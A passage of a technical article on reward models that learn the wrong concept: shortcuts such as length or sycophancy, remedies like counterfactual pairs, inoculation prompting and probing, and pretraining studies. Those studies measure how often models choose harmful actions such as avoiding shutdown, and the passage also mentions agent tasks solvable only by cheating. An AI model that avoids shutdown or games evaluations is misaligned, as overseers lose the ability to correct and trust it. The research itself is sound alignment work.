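| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 200 | 250 | 0 |
| ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 120 | 250 | 50 |
| ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 60 | 250 | 50 |
| ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 20 | 250 | 50 |
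| ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 30 | 250 | 50 |
| ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 10 | 250 | 50 |
| ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 10 | 250 | 50 |
| ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0 | 250 | 250 |

Before any changes, a reward model that only measured length would be wrong on 2,880 pairs, so training would correct it often. One that only recognised the helpful persona would be wrong on 300, or 3%. Length and the persona both favour the wrong response in only 80 pairs, so a model that combined the two would seldom be clearly wrong, and checking the rivals one at a time would miss this.

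The developer replaces 1,750 of the pairs on which the intended concept and its rivals all agree with newly written ones, which brings every cell to at least 250. Holding out 600 pairs leaves 9,400 for training, of which 1,400 (15%) count against the persona. The persona's disadvantage in total loss rises from $300m$ to $1{,}400m$, although the training set is slightly smaller.

The last cell makes a good test because all four rivals favour the rejected response. A reward model that relied only on one of them, or on a sum of them with positive weights, would get every pair wrong. The model also could not have learned to treat such pairs as a special case, since none were in the training data. A score well below 100% would suggest that the model still relies on these rivals or on one the developer did not list.

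### Writing the new pairs

One cheap way to make a new pair is to keep both responses and change the instruction so that the label reverses. If the prompt asks for an explanation of rainbows for a six-year-old, people prefer the simple answer to the page of optics. If it asks for one for a physics student, they prefer the optics. A reward model that looks only at the responses gives them the same score difference $d$ both times, so its combined loss on the two versions is

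$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d) \ge 1.39,$$

with the minimum at $d = 0$. Length, register and every other property of the responses alone therefore stop being useful on these pairs. The probability of a response given the prompt can change with the prompt, so the developer has to score that again. The changes to the instructions also need variety, or the model may learn a new shortcut, such as reversing its usual preference whenever the prompt contains "physics".

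Wrong labels can make the cells look fuller than they are. Suppose the persona truly favours the worse response in 200 of 10,000 pairs, and 2% of all labels are wrong. Wrong labels then make the persona appear to fail on 196 of the other 9,800 pairs. They also hide four of the 200 real failures, so 392 pairs look like failures, and half of those are errors. The errors add no evidence against the persona, because a reward model that followed the intended concept would have the same loss on them. Somebody should reread the pairs in the small cells to find these errors.

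If it is hard to find pairs in which a rival concept favours the worse response, developers can also use ties. For example, they can train the model to give two equally good responses an even chance of winning when one is longer. A model that scores the longer response 4 points higher then has a loss of 2.02, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores them equally. Such ties penalise reliance on length, but they cannot teach the intended concept. Some ties help more than others, and *Selective Tie Learning* picks them from a fixed pool by estimating how much each one would change the model's reliance on spurious features.

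### What edited examples achieve

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to make disambiguating examples by hand, revising each text so that a different label became correct while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. In one task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the model's accuracy after training on different data.

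| Training data | Original test pairs | Pairs with a revised premise | Pairs with a revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 8,300 original and revised pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

On revised premises, using 60 times as many original pairs raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while replacing most of the 8,300 pairs with revised ones raised it by 20. Revising the premise changes the label but not the hypothesis, so a model can no longer do well using the hypothesis alone. Kaushik and colleagues found that a small network given only the hypotheses was right 69% of the time on the standard test, and 44% of the time after retraining on the combined data.

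The larger set of original pairs still gave the best results on the other two tests. The revised test pairs also came from the same editing process as the revised training pairs, which favours the model trained on revisions. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) removes that advantage by testing on data from other sources. On that data, adding revised examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and it sometimes made models less robust on tests designed to expose shortcuts.

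Minimal edits have a weakness that may contribute to this. Suppose a film review says the plot is dull and the acting is wooden, and an editor makes it positive by changing "dull" to "gripping" and adding that the plot outweighs the acting. "Wooden" now appears with both labels, so the pair teaches the model to ignore it, even though it is a sign of a bad review. Edits that change more of the text partly avoid this problem. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that sentiment classifiers trained with looser, automatically generated edits did better on most out-of-domain tests than classifiers trained with people's minimal edits. The classifiers trained with minimal edits did better on tests that people had also written by editing.

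In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger language model improve each rejected response with as few changes as possible, so that the two versions shared most of their wording, length and format. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using 10,000 instructions. With GPT-4o as the editor, adding these pairs raised average accuracy from 72.7% to 76.8% on RewardBench and from 57.3% to 58.8% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses. Even with the full method, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons was 32.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the reward model probably still relied on style. The editor had also written every chosen response but not every rejected one, which could give the reward model a new cue.

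### Letting the model ask for labels

A developer with a large pool of unlabelled examples could use the model to help choose which ones people should label. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used uncertainty sampling, a common form of active learning. They fine-tuned a model on a small labelled set, obtained labels for the unlabelled examples on which its top prediction had the lowest probability, and repeated the process.

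One dataset consists of photographs of birds on artificial backgrounds. In training, 95% of landbirds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds on water, so the background nearly always predicts the label. Uncertainty sampling picked far more pictures in which the bird and background don't match than random sampling did. It raised accuracy on a balanced test by 11 points overall and by 25 points on the mismatched pictures, and it matched random sampling's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels.

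Uncertainty sampling helped only with pretrained models; without pretraining, it made no difference or did harm. Tamkin and colleagues found that bird type and background were much easier to separate linearly in the pretrained networks, which suggests that a model needs to represent both features before it can detect that they conflict. Their one text experiment used RoBERTa-Large to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, which is closer to an evaluator's task. The gain there was only 1 point on average and 2.5 points for the reviewers on whom the model did worst.

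For a reward model, uncertainty sampling selects the pairs with the smallest score difference. It finds disambiguating pairs most easily when the model relies on both concepts. In the earlier friendliness example, suppose training has continued until a friendly, true response beats an unfriendly, false one by 4 points. If the base model represents friendliness and truth equally strongly, a friendly, false response and an unfriendly, true one get the same score, so that pair is selected first. If it represents friendliness three times as strongly, the false response wins by 3.2 points. The model then assigns 96% probability to the wrong answer, and many ordinary pairs would be selected before this one. Uncertainty sampling is therefore least helpful when the model already relies mostly on the default concept, a problem the cross-tabulation does not have.

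### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited responses without adding them to the training data. Rules rewrite the chosen response to neutralise formatting, verbosity, tone and stock phrases while preserving its content. If the reward model's preference depends on those features, its score margin over the rejected response will change. The sensitivity $s$ of a pair is the average change in margin, plus a penalty for each rewrite that reverses the preference, and the pair's loss then gets the weight

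$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

If the chosen response leads by 2 points before the rewrite and 1.5 after it, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the pair keeps half its weight. If the chosen response instead falls behind by 0.2 after the rewrite, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the HelpSteer3 preference data. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one, while accuracy on easy comparisons hardly changed. When the researchers calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training, because the shortcuts a model will depend on can't be identified before it has learned to rank responses.

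The gains are substantial for a method that needs no new labels, although 50% is no better than guessing. Reweighting also cannot help when no pair in the data separates the intended concept from a rival, because both then fit equally well under any weights. Simple rules can remove a bulleted list but cannot rewrite a response as if a different sort of person had written it.

### Finding rivals that nobody listed

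The cross-tabulation covers only the rivals a developer thinks of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate that step. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method then tests each pattern in three stages:

- It counts how often the pattern occurs with each label, and keeps patterns whose association is statistically significant and appears again in held-out data.
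- It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the trained classifier still tends to predict the associated label.
- It has a language model edit the pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's probability for that label falls.

The last two stages matter because a classifier may not use every pattern in its data. In a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. Both classifiers had the same training data, so the difference between them must come from the models.

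Using the patterns to rebalance training raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test of the word-overlap shortcut. In toxic comment classification, six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups, although the method had no demographic labels. Retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% achieved earlier with hand-labelled groups. But with another retraining method, patterns made from single words worked better.

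Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for patterns in RewardBench 2, without testing any reward model. Length and formatting predicted many of the labels in one subset, as did markdown headers in another. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of the label it predicted by 161. But refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so this pattern may partly reflect the intended concept. Someone has to judge whether it does, and then add harmless requests that sound dangerous, where refusing is wrong.

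A persona is harder to detect with code than the number of items in a list. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead look for features of a language model's internal activity that differ between chosen and rejected responses. This can reveal broader concepts, such as sycophancy, before anyone trains on the data.

### Changing what an example implies

Inoculation prompting keeps the training response the same but changes the instruction to ask for the unwanted behaviour. For example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

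The persona account explains this through Bayes' rule. Suppose 1% of the characters a model can simulate are malicious. Asked for ordinary code, malicious characters write insecure code half the time and others do so 1% of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability that its author is malicious to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 34\%.$$

If the user asks for insecure code and every persona would supply it 90% of the time, supplying it isn't evidence of a malicious persona, so the probability of one stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues describe inoculation this way, as changing what the training example implies about the Assistant. Tan and colleagues explain it without personas. They propose that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change its general behaviour.

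Researchers have tried inoculation on at least one evaluator. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Adding the sentence "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", or a similar one, to the training prompts recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost by relying on ambiance. No training review broke the pattern, so inoculation partly substituted for disambiguating examples.

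The more strongly a prompt made the original model favour ambiance, the better it worked as an inoculation (correlation 0.90). But the inoculated classifier relied more on ambiance when the test prompt instructed it to. The method, like the cross-tabulation, also requires the developer to know the rival in advance.

Part of the effect may arise simply because inoculation makes the training prompts different from the test prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026) point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that this difference can itself weaken the trained behavior at test time. Wichers and colleagues partly controlled for this by using sentences about food or shoe size instead of ambiance, and those sentences worked much less well.

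No one appears to have published a test of inoculation on a reward model with a scoring layer. In the closest experiment, Bhalla and colleagues altered 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset so that the chosen response showed a trait such as overconfidence and the rejected one did not. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the trait in a Llama model trained with DPO, but they measured what the model wrote, not how it scored responses.

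The effect may be weaker in reward models. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so if an added sentence such as "Longer answers score higher here" raises both scores equally, it has no effect on the loss. It helps only if the model learns to score longer answers higher when the sentence is present. An instruction-tuned judge can already follow such a sentence, but a new scoring layer has to learn how the sentence should affect the score.

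### When nobody can label the disputed cases

Filling the empty cells requires correct labels, and for some concepts nobody can supply them. If the rival to truth is what a labeller would believe, as in the diamond thought experiment, the label matches the labeller's belief even where that belief is wrong. Each pair mislabelled this way adds to $b$ in the formula, so collecting more of them makes the problem worse.

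Some rivals can be separated from the intended concept even when nobody knows the correct label. For example, nobody may know whether a research plan is sound, but a reformatted copy is as sound as the original, so the developer can train the model to score the two equally. Such pairs can separate soundness from length, formatting and register, but not from the labeller's beliefs, because both versions make the same claims.

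Another approach, used in GENIES, is to train the evaluator on easy examples that people can check and rely on it to generalise to harder ones. The developer can choose easy examples in which the correct answer differs from the one suggested by the persona, a popular misconception or a surface feature. This choice matters because the GENIES reward models failed mainly when the test examples distinguished between concepts that the training examples had not.

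In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the approach with features that compete with truth. In one version, they trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem. They also tested methods that use no labels, such as searching for a direction in the hidden states that separates contradictory statements.

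Adding a character to the prompt who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most salient of the three features to the model. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more than factual correctness, even when the prompt was about correctness.

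Easy-to-hard training did have an advantage in detecting malicious computer commands when 99% or 100% of the available examples were safe, as they might be in practice. A probe trained on the easy number statements was unaffected by this imbalance. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. With the 8B model, the figure was only 67%. Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods helped only sometimes. The language model was not fine-tuned in any of these experiments, so a fine-tuned evaluator could do better or worse.

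A developer can run a proxy test, as Clymer and colleagues did, in a field where the answers are known but not used in training. For example, people without medical training could label pairs of medical answers, and doctors could then check whether the resulting reward model favours correct answers or repeats the labellers' mistakes. A failure would show that the method can go wrong in the way the developer fears.

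A success is harder to interpret. If a method passed 69 independent proxy tests without a failure, the usual statistical bound would put its failure rate below about 4%, with 95% confidence. But this holds only if the real task resembles a random draw from the same collection of tests, and developers want the evaluator for tasks that differ from anything people can check. The choice of test also matters. If the untrained labellers happened to be right about every medical question in the set, a reward model that had learned to predict their beliefs would give the same answers as one that had learned the truth, and the test could not distinguish the two.

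## Reading concepts directly and changing the pretrained model

Two other remedies depend less on new labels. A developer can read the intended concept from the hidden states of the unchanged base model, or change the base model beforehand so that the concept is easier to use.

### Finding a direction with averages

The simplest way to read out a concept is to collect the hidden states of examples with and without it, then subtract one average from the other:

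$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

A new text scores higher the further its hidden state lies in the direction θ.

A mean-difference direction can work better than a probe trained by logistic regression. Suppose truth points along (1, 0) in the hidden state and friendliness along (0.6, 0.8), and friendliness varies at random in the data. The mean difference is (1, 0), because friendliness averages out. Logistic regression tilts towards (0.8, −0.6), which ignores friendliness but is no longer the direction of truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this problem and tests both kinds of direction by adding them to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states for false statements. On a scale where 1 means the model then labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones, one mean-difference direction scored 0.85 and the matching logistic direction scored 0.33.

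Averaging removes a rival feature only if it is unrelated to the labels. If every positive example is friendly and true, at (3, 1), and every negative example is neither, at (0, 0), the mean difference is (3, 1). Friendliness then counts nine times as much as truth, as it did after the first step of training, so underspecified data are a problem for this method too.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements transferred better than probes trained only on "larger than" statements, probably because a feature that correlates with truth in one kind of statement can correlate with falsehood in the other. Probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets where probability and truth diverged, so the models represent something about truth beyond likelihood. But the statements were too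 simple to show whether the models represent truth or common belief.

### Contrast pairs and Contrast-Consistent Search

A contrast pair is one text with two opposite endings, such as "Is Titan a moon of Saturn? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". Subtracting the model's hidden state for one version from its hidden state for the other cancels most of what they share, including topic, length and register.

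Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used such pairs to look for truth without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Run both versions of every question through the model and record the hidden states.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state, which removes the difference between the two words.
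3. Train a linear probe to give the versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, by minimising
$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$
4. Average $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1, and the second penalizes the probe for assigning 0.5 to both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine whether a high probability means "true" or "false", so the researchers used whichever interpretation was more accurate.

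CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for prompting the same models and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

### How these methods did on GENIES

Clymer and colleagues used LLaMA-30B to compare several methods with ordinary fine-tuning on 15 of their hardest distribution shifts. Mass Mean Shift computes mean-difference directions in the 48 attention heads that best classify the source data, then compares two responses by how well the difference between them matches those directions. Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) does the same with the hidden states of 16 layers.

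Contrastive Representation Arithmetic (CRA) combines mean differences with contrast pairs. It follows each response with a question about whether the response follows the instruction, answered both ways, and computes

$$\theta = \text{average of } \big[(\text{chosen, yes}) - (\text{chosen, no})\big] - \big[(\text{rejected, yes}) - (\text{rejected, no})\big],$$

where each term is a hidden activation. The difference between "yes" and "no" cancels out, while the difference between a true and a false answer adds up.

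The table shows average differential elicitation, which is the improvement over the likelihood baseline as a share of capability. The last three columns show accuracies on particular targets after training on general instructions and exams. These accuracies were calculated from the published differential elicitation.

| Method | Differential elicitation, 15 shifts | Requests for wrong answers | Common misconceptions | Sycophancy (mimicry) |
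|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 11% | 55% | 74% |
| LAT (better of two prompts) | 9% | 13% | 50% | 91% |
| CRA | 9% | 14% | 49% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 4% | 10% | 64% | 42% |
| CCS | 4% | 55% | 64% | 62% |
| Random guessing | −1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ceiling (training on the target) | 48% | 95% | 94% | 97% |

Mass Mean Shift did best, but it reached only a quarter of the ceiling. On six of the 15 shifts, it was close to random guessing or worse. One of these was requests for wrong answers, where it failed almost as badly as fine-tuning. CCS avoided that failure, but probably not because it had found instruction-following, since it averaged only 53% even when the researchers fitted it to the target data.

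Nearly all of Mass Mean Shift's lead over fine-tuning comes from two shifts, sycophancy and length. On the length shift, where the preferred response was always shorter in training and longer in the test, Mass Mean Shift was about 60% accurate, while fine-tuning was almost always wrong. Clymer and colleagues also picked shifts on which fine-tuning did badly, which favoured the alternatives. Across all the shifts, Mass Mean Shift and fine-tuning tied at 7% on the extreme ones, and Mass Mean Shift led by 14% to 9% on the probing ones.

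A few labelled examples from the target distribution could have more effect than any of these methods. For most shifts, including the one for sycophancy, fine-tuning generalised completely differently once six of the 650 training examples came from the target distribution. Length was an exception, because the reward model kept using the length rule even when 10% of the examples contradicted it. Reading out a direction may therefore be most useful when a rival rule is so easy to learn that the model keeps using it despite a moderate number of counterexamples.

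### Finding the most prominent feature instead of truth

CCS replaces labels with a consistency requirement, but that requirement is also underspecified. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 for questions that mention a planet and 0 for all others. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has a loss of

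$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0,$$

although it reveals nothing about the answers.

The researchers then showed that this happens in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and applied unsupervised methods to the hidden states of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The resulting probes detected the added word, and their accuracy at telling whether the review was positive fell to chance. CCS detected the word perfectly from many, but not all, random starting points.

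In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice classified texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, even though she had not yet commented on the text being classified. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

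Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have this problem too, because language models probably represent what different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. This is similar to the persona explanation for reward models, but the experiment with Alice's stated opinion does not show that the model represented her as a person. As the researchers point out, the probe could simply detect whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt. A probe trained on labels still worked well in all their experiments, so the correct answers could still be read from the model.

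Canavan and colleagues found the same pattern with online comments. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, nearly every method they tested tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Combining many probes helped on political statements but not reliably elsewhere. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalising clusters of similar pairs separately to remove distracting features, but Canavan and colleagues tried this and did not think it changed their conclusions.

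A concept that does not stand out to the model is equally hard to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun. A method that searches for mutually predictable labels did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem is unrelated to the sun.

### Probes as evaluators

Probes have done better at judging the quality of text, where the intended concept may already be prominent. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) built contrast pairs that named either the first or the second text as the better one. Without using labels, they found the direction in which the differences between hidden states varied most. In four model families, judgments based on this direction agreed with human judgments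 more often than prompting did, with one exception.

Training a probe with labels improved its accuracy on the dataset the labels came from but often made it less accurate on other datasets. With Llama 3.1 70B, a supervised probe trained on one set of news summaries had an F1 score of 0.63 on another set (1 is perfect), while an unsupervised probe scored 0.77. The supervised probe may have learned features specific to its dataset from the labels. All the models had been instruction-tuned, and most had also had preference training, so a general representation of quality might be less prominent in a model that was only pretrained.

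*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied cases where the judge's verdict is wrong. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse response looks better, 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, while probes trained on the judges' hidden states agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of this could come from length, since always choosing the shorter response scores 79.9%. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

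The probes' advantage over the verdicts depended on the benchmark. On JudgeBench, where length hardly predicts the correct answer, the probes scored 54.8% and the verdicts 54.5%. The LLMBar probes were trained on labelled examples from LLMBar, which are disambiguating examples for a judge that favours appearances. The LLMBar results therefore show that a judge can represent the intended concept without using it, but not that a developer could find the concept without such examples.

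Deleting the direction for length removed the judges' length bias but left their agreement with people unchanged. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that, in reward models with a scoring layer, a reading from a middle layer correlated more strongly with human labels than the final score did, by 0.2 to 0.3. Fine-tuning may therefore leave useful information in a reward model that its score does not reflect.

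The two studies' results conflict on whether a developer should prefer a probe to fine-tuning. Maiya and colleagues' supervised probes beat Gemma 2 judges fine-tuned on the same number of labels. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's comparison, judges averaged 55.0% before any training, 63.4% with a probe and 72.4% after fine-tuning with LoRA. Their probe did beat full fine-tuning, but they had not optimised the training settings, so which method does better probably depends on how well the developer fine-tunes.

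Probes can also help detect unreliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), probes trained on JudgeBench predicted which verdicts on another benchmark would change if the responses swapped places. Depending on the judge, they rated a verdict that changed as more likely to change than one that didn't 69% to 85% of the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which uses probes to estimate a judge's uncertainty, notes that probes require access to the judge's hidden states and correct verdicts to train on, and may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

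### Changing the text a model learns from

The easiest way to change what is prominent in the base model is to choose a different base model. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma can inherit different values even when trained on the same preference data. But a new base model may also bring unwanted defaults. Filtering the pretraining text or adding to it gives more control.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI systems. One version used the normal text, and another left out documents flagged by a list of blocked terms, about 9% of the total. Two more added synthetic stories, articles and papers in which AIs behaved well or badly, which made up about 1% of the training tokens.

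The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
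| Normal | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of AIs behaving well worked much better than removing text about AI. One possible reason is that many of the added documents describe an AI considering and rejecting a harmful action, while the filtered text contains few examples of AIs facing such a choice.

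The effect lasted through instruction tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on normal text. Without that prompt, adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% harmful choices against 13.2%). Adding the documents lowered average performance on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. However, the researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run per condition, and the bad examples had an inconsistent effect. After instruction tuning and DPO, the model trained on bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on normal text.

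### How far the effect reaches

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported testing the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics and code but no safety training.

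The copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples behaved similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on bad examples did best on one test of concern for people's well-being. On agent tasks, such as programming tasks that could be completed only by cheating, all three copies had similar average scores.

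Both studies therefore found an effect on tests that resembled the added text, but only Tice and colleagues' results suggest that it is large and lasting. Tice and colleagues did not test conversations or agents, so the studies do not directly contradict each other in those settings. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, not far below the 500 million in Tice and colleagues' smallest intervention, but its model was more capable and went through different later training. Any of these differences could explain OpenAI's smaller effect.

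OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind might make the subject of AI alignment more salient, which would help later training teach good behaviour. Similarly, in Anguita and colleagues' diagonal network, pretraining made a feature easier to reuse, but the later labels determined its direction.

### What would carry over to evaluators

Both studies measured what a language model chose or wrote as an assistant, and neither trained or tested an evaluator. A model that avoids a harmful action could still give a high score to someone else's description of one. A reward model with a new scoring layer inherits the hidden states behind the assistant's choices, but it does not directly inherit the choices themselves.

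If text added to pretraining mainly makes a subject more salient, a reward model could need fewer examples to distinguish the intended concept from alternatives, but it would still need some. If the text also teaches the model which behaviour to expect, it could change which behaviour the reward model favours when the labels don't settle the choice. The closest evidence from evaluators suggests modest effects, since partisan pretraining usually changed the accuracy of Feng and colleagues' classifiers by only a few percentage points. But those classifiers were trained on tens of thousands of labels, which left less room for pretraining to affect the results.

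The text would also have to show the difference between unwanted false statements and requested ones. Stories about well-behaved AIs are unlikely to teach a reward model to accept a wrong answer that the user requested. More relevant documents might show teachers writing false options for a quiz and colleagues checking that every option is false. Filtering could make this failure worse, because a filter that removes false statements would also remove text in which someone asked for a false statement.
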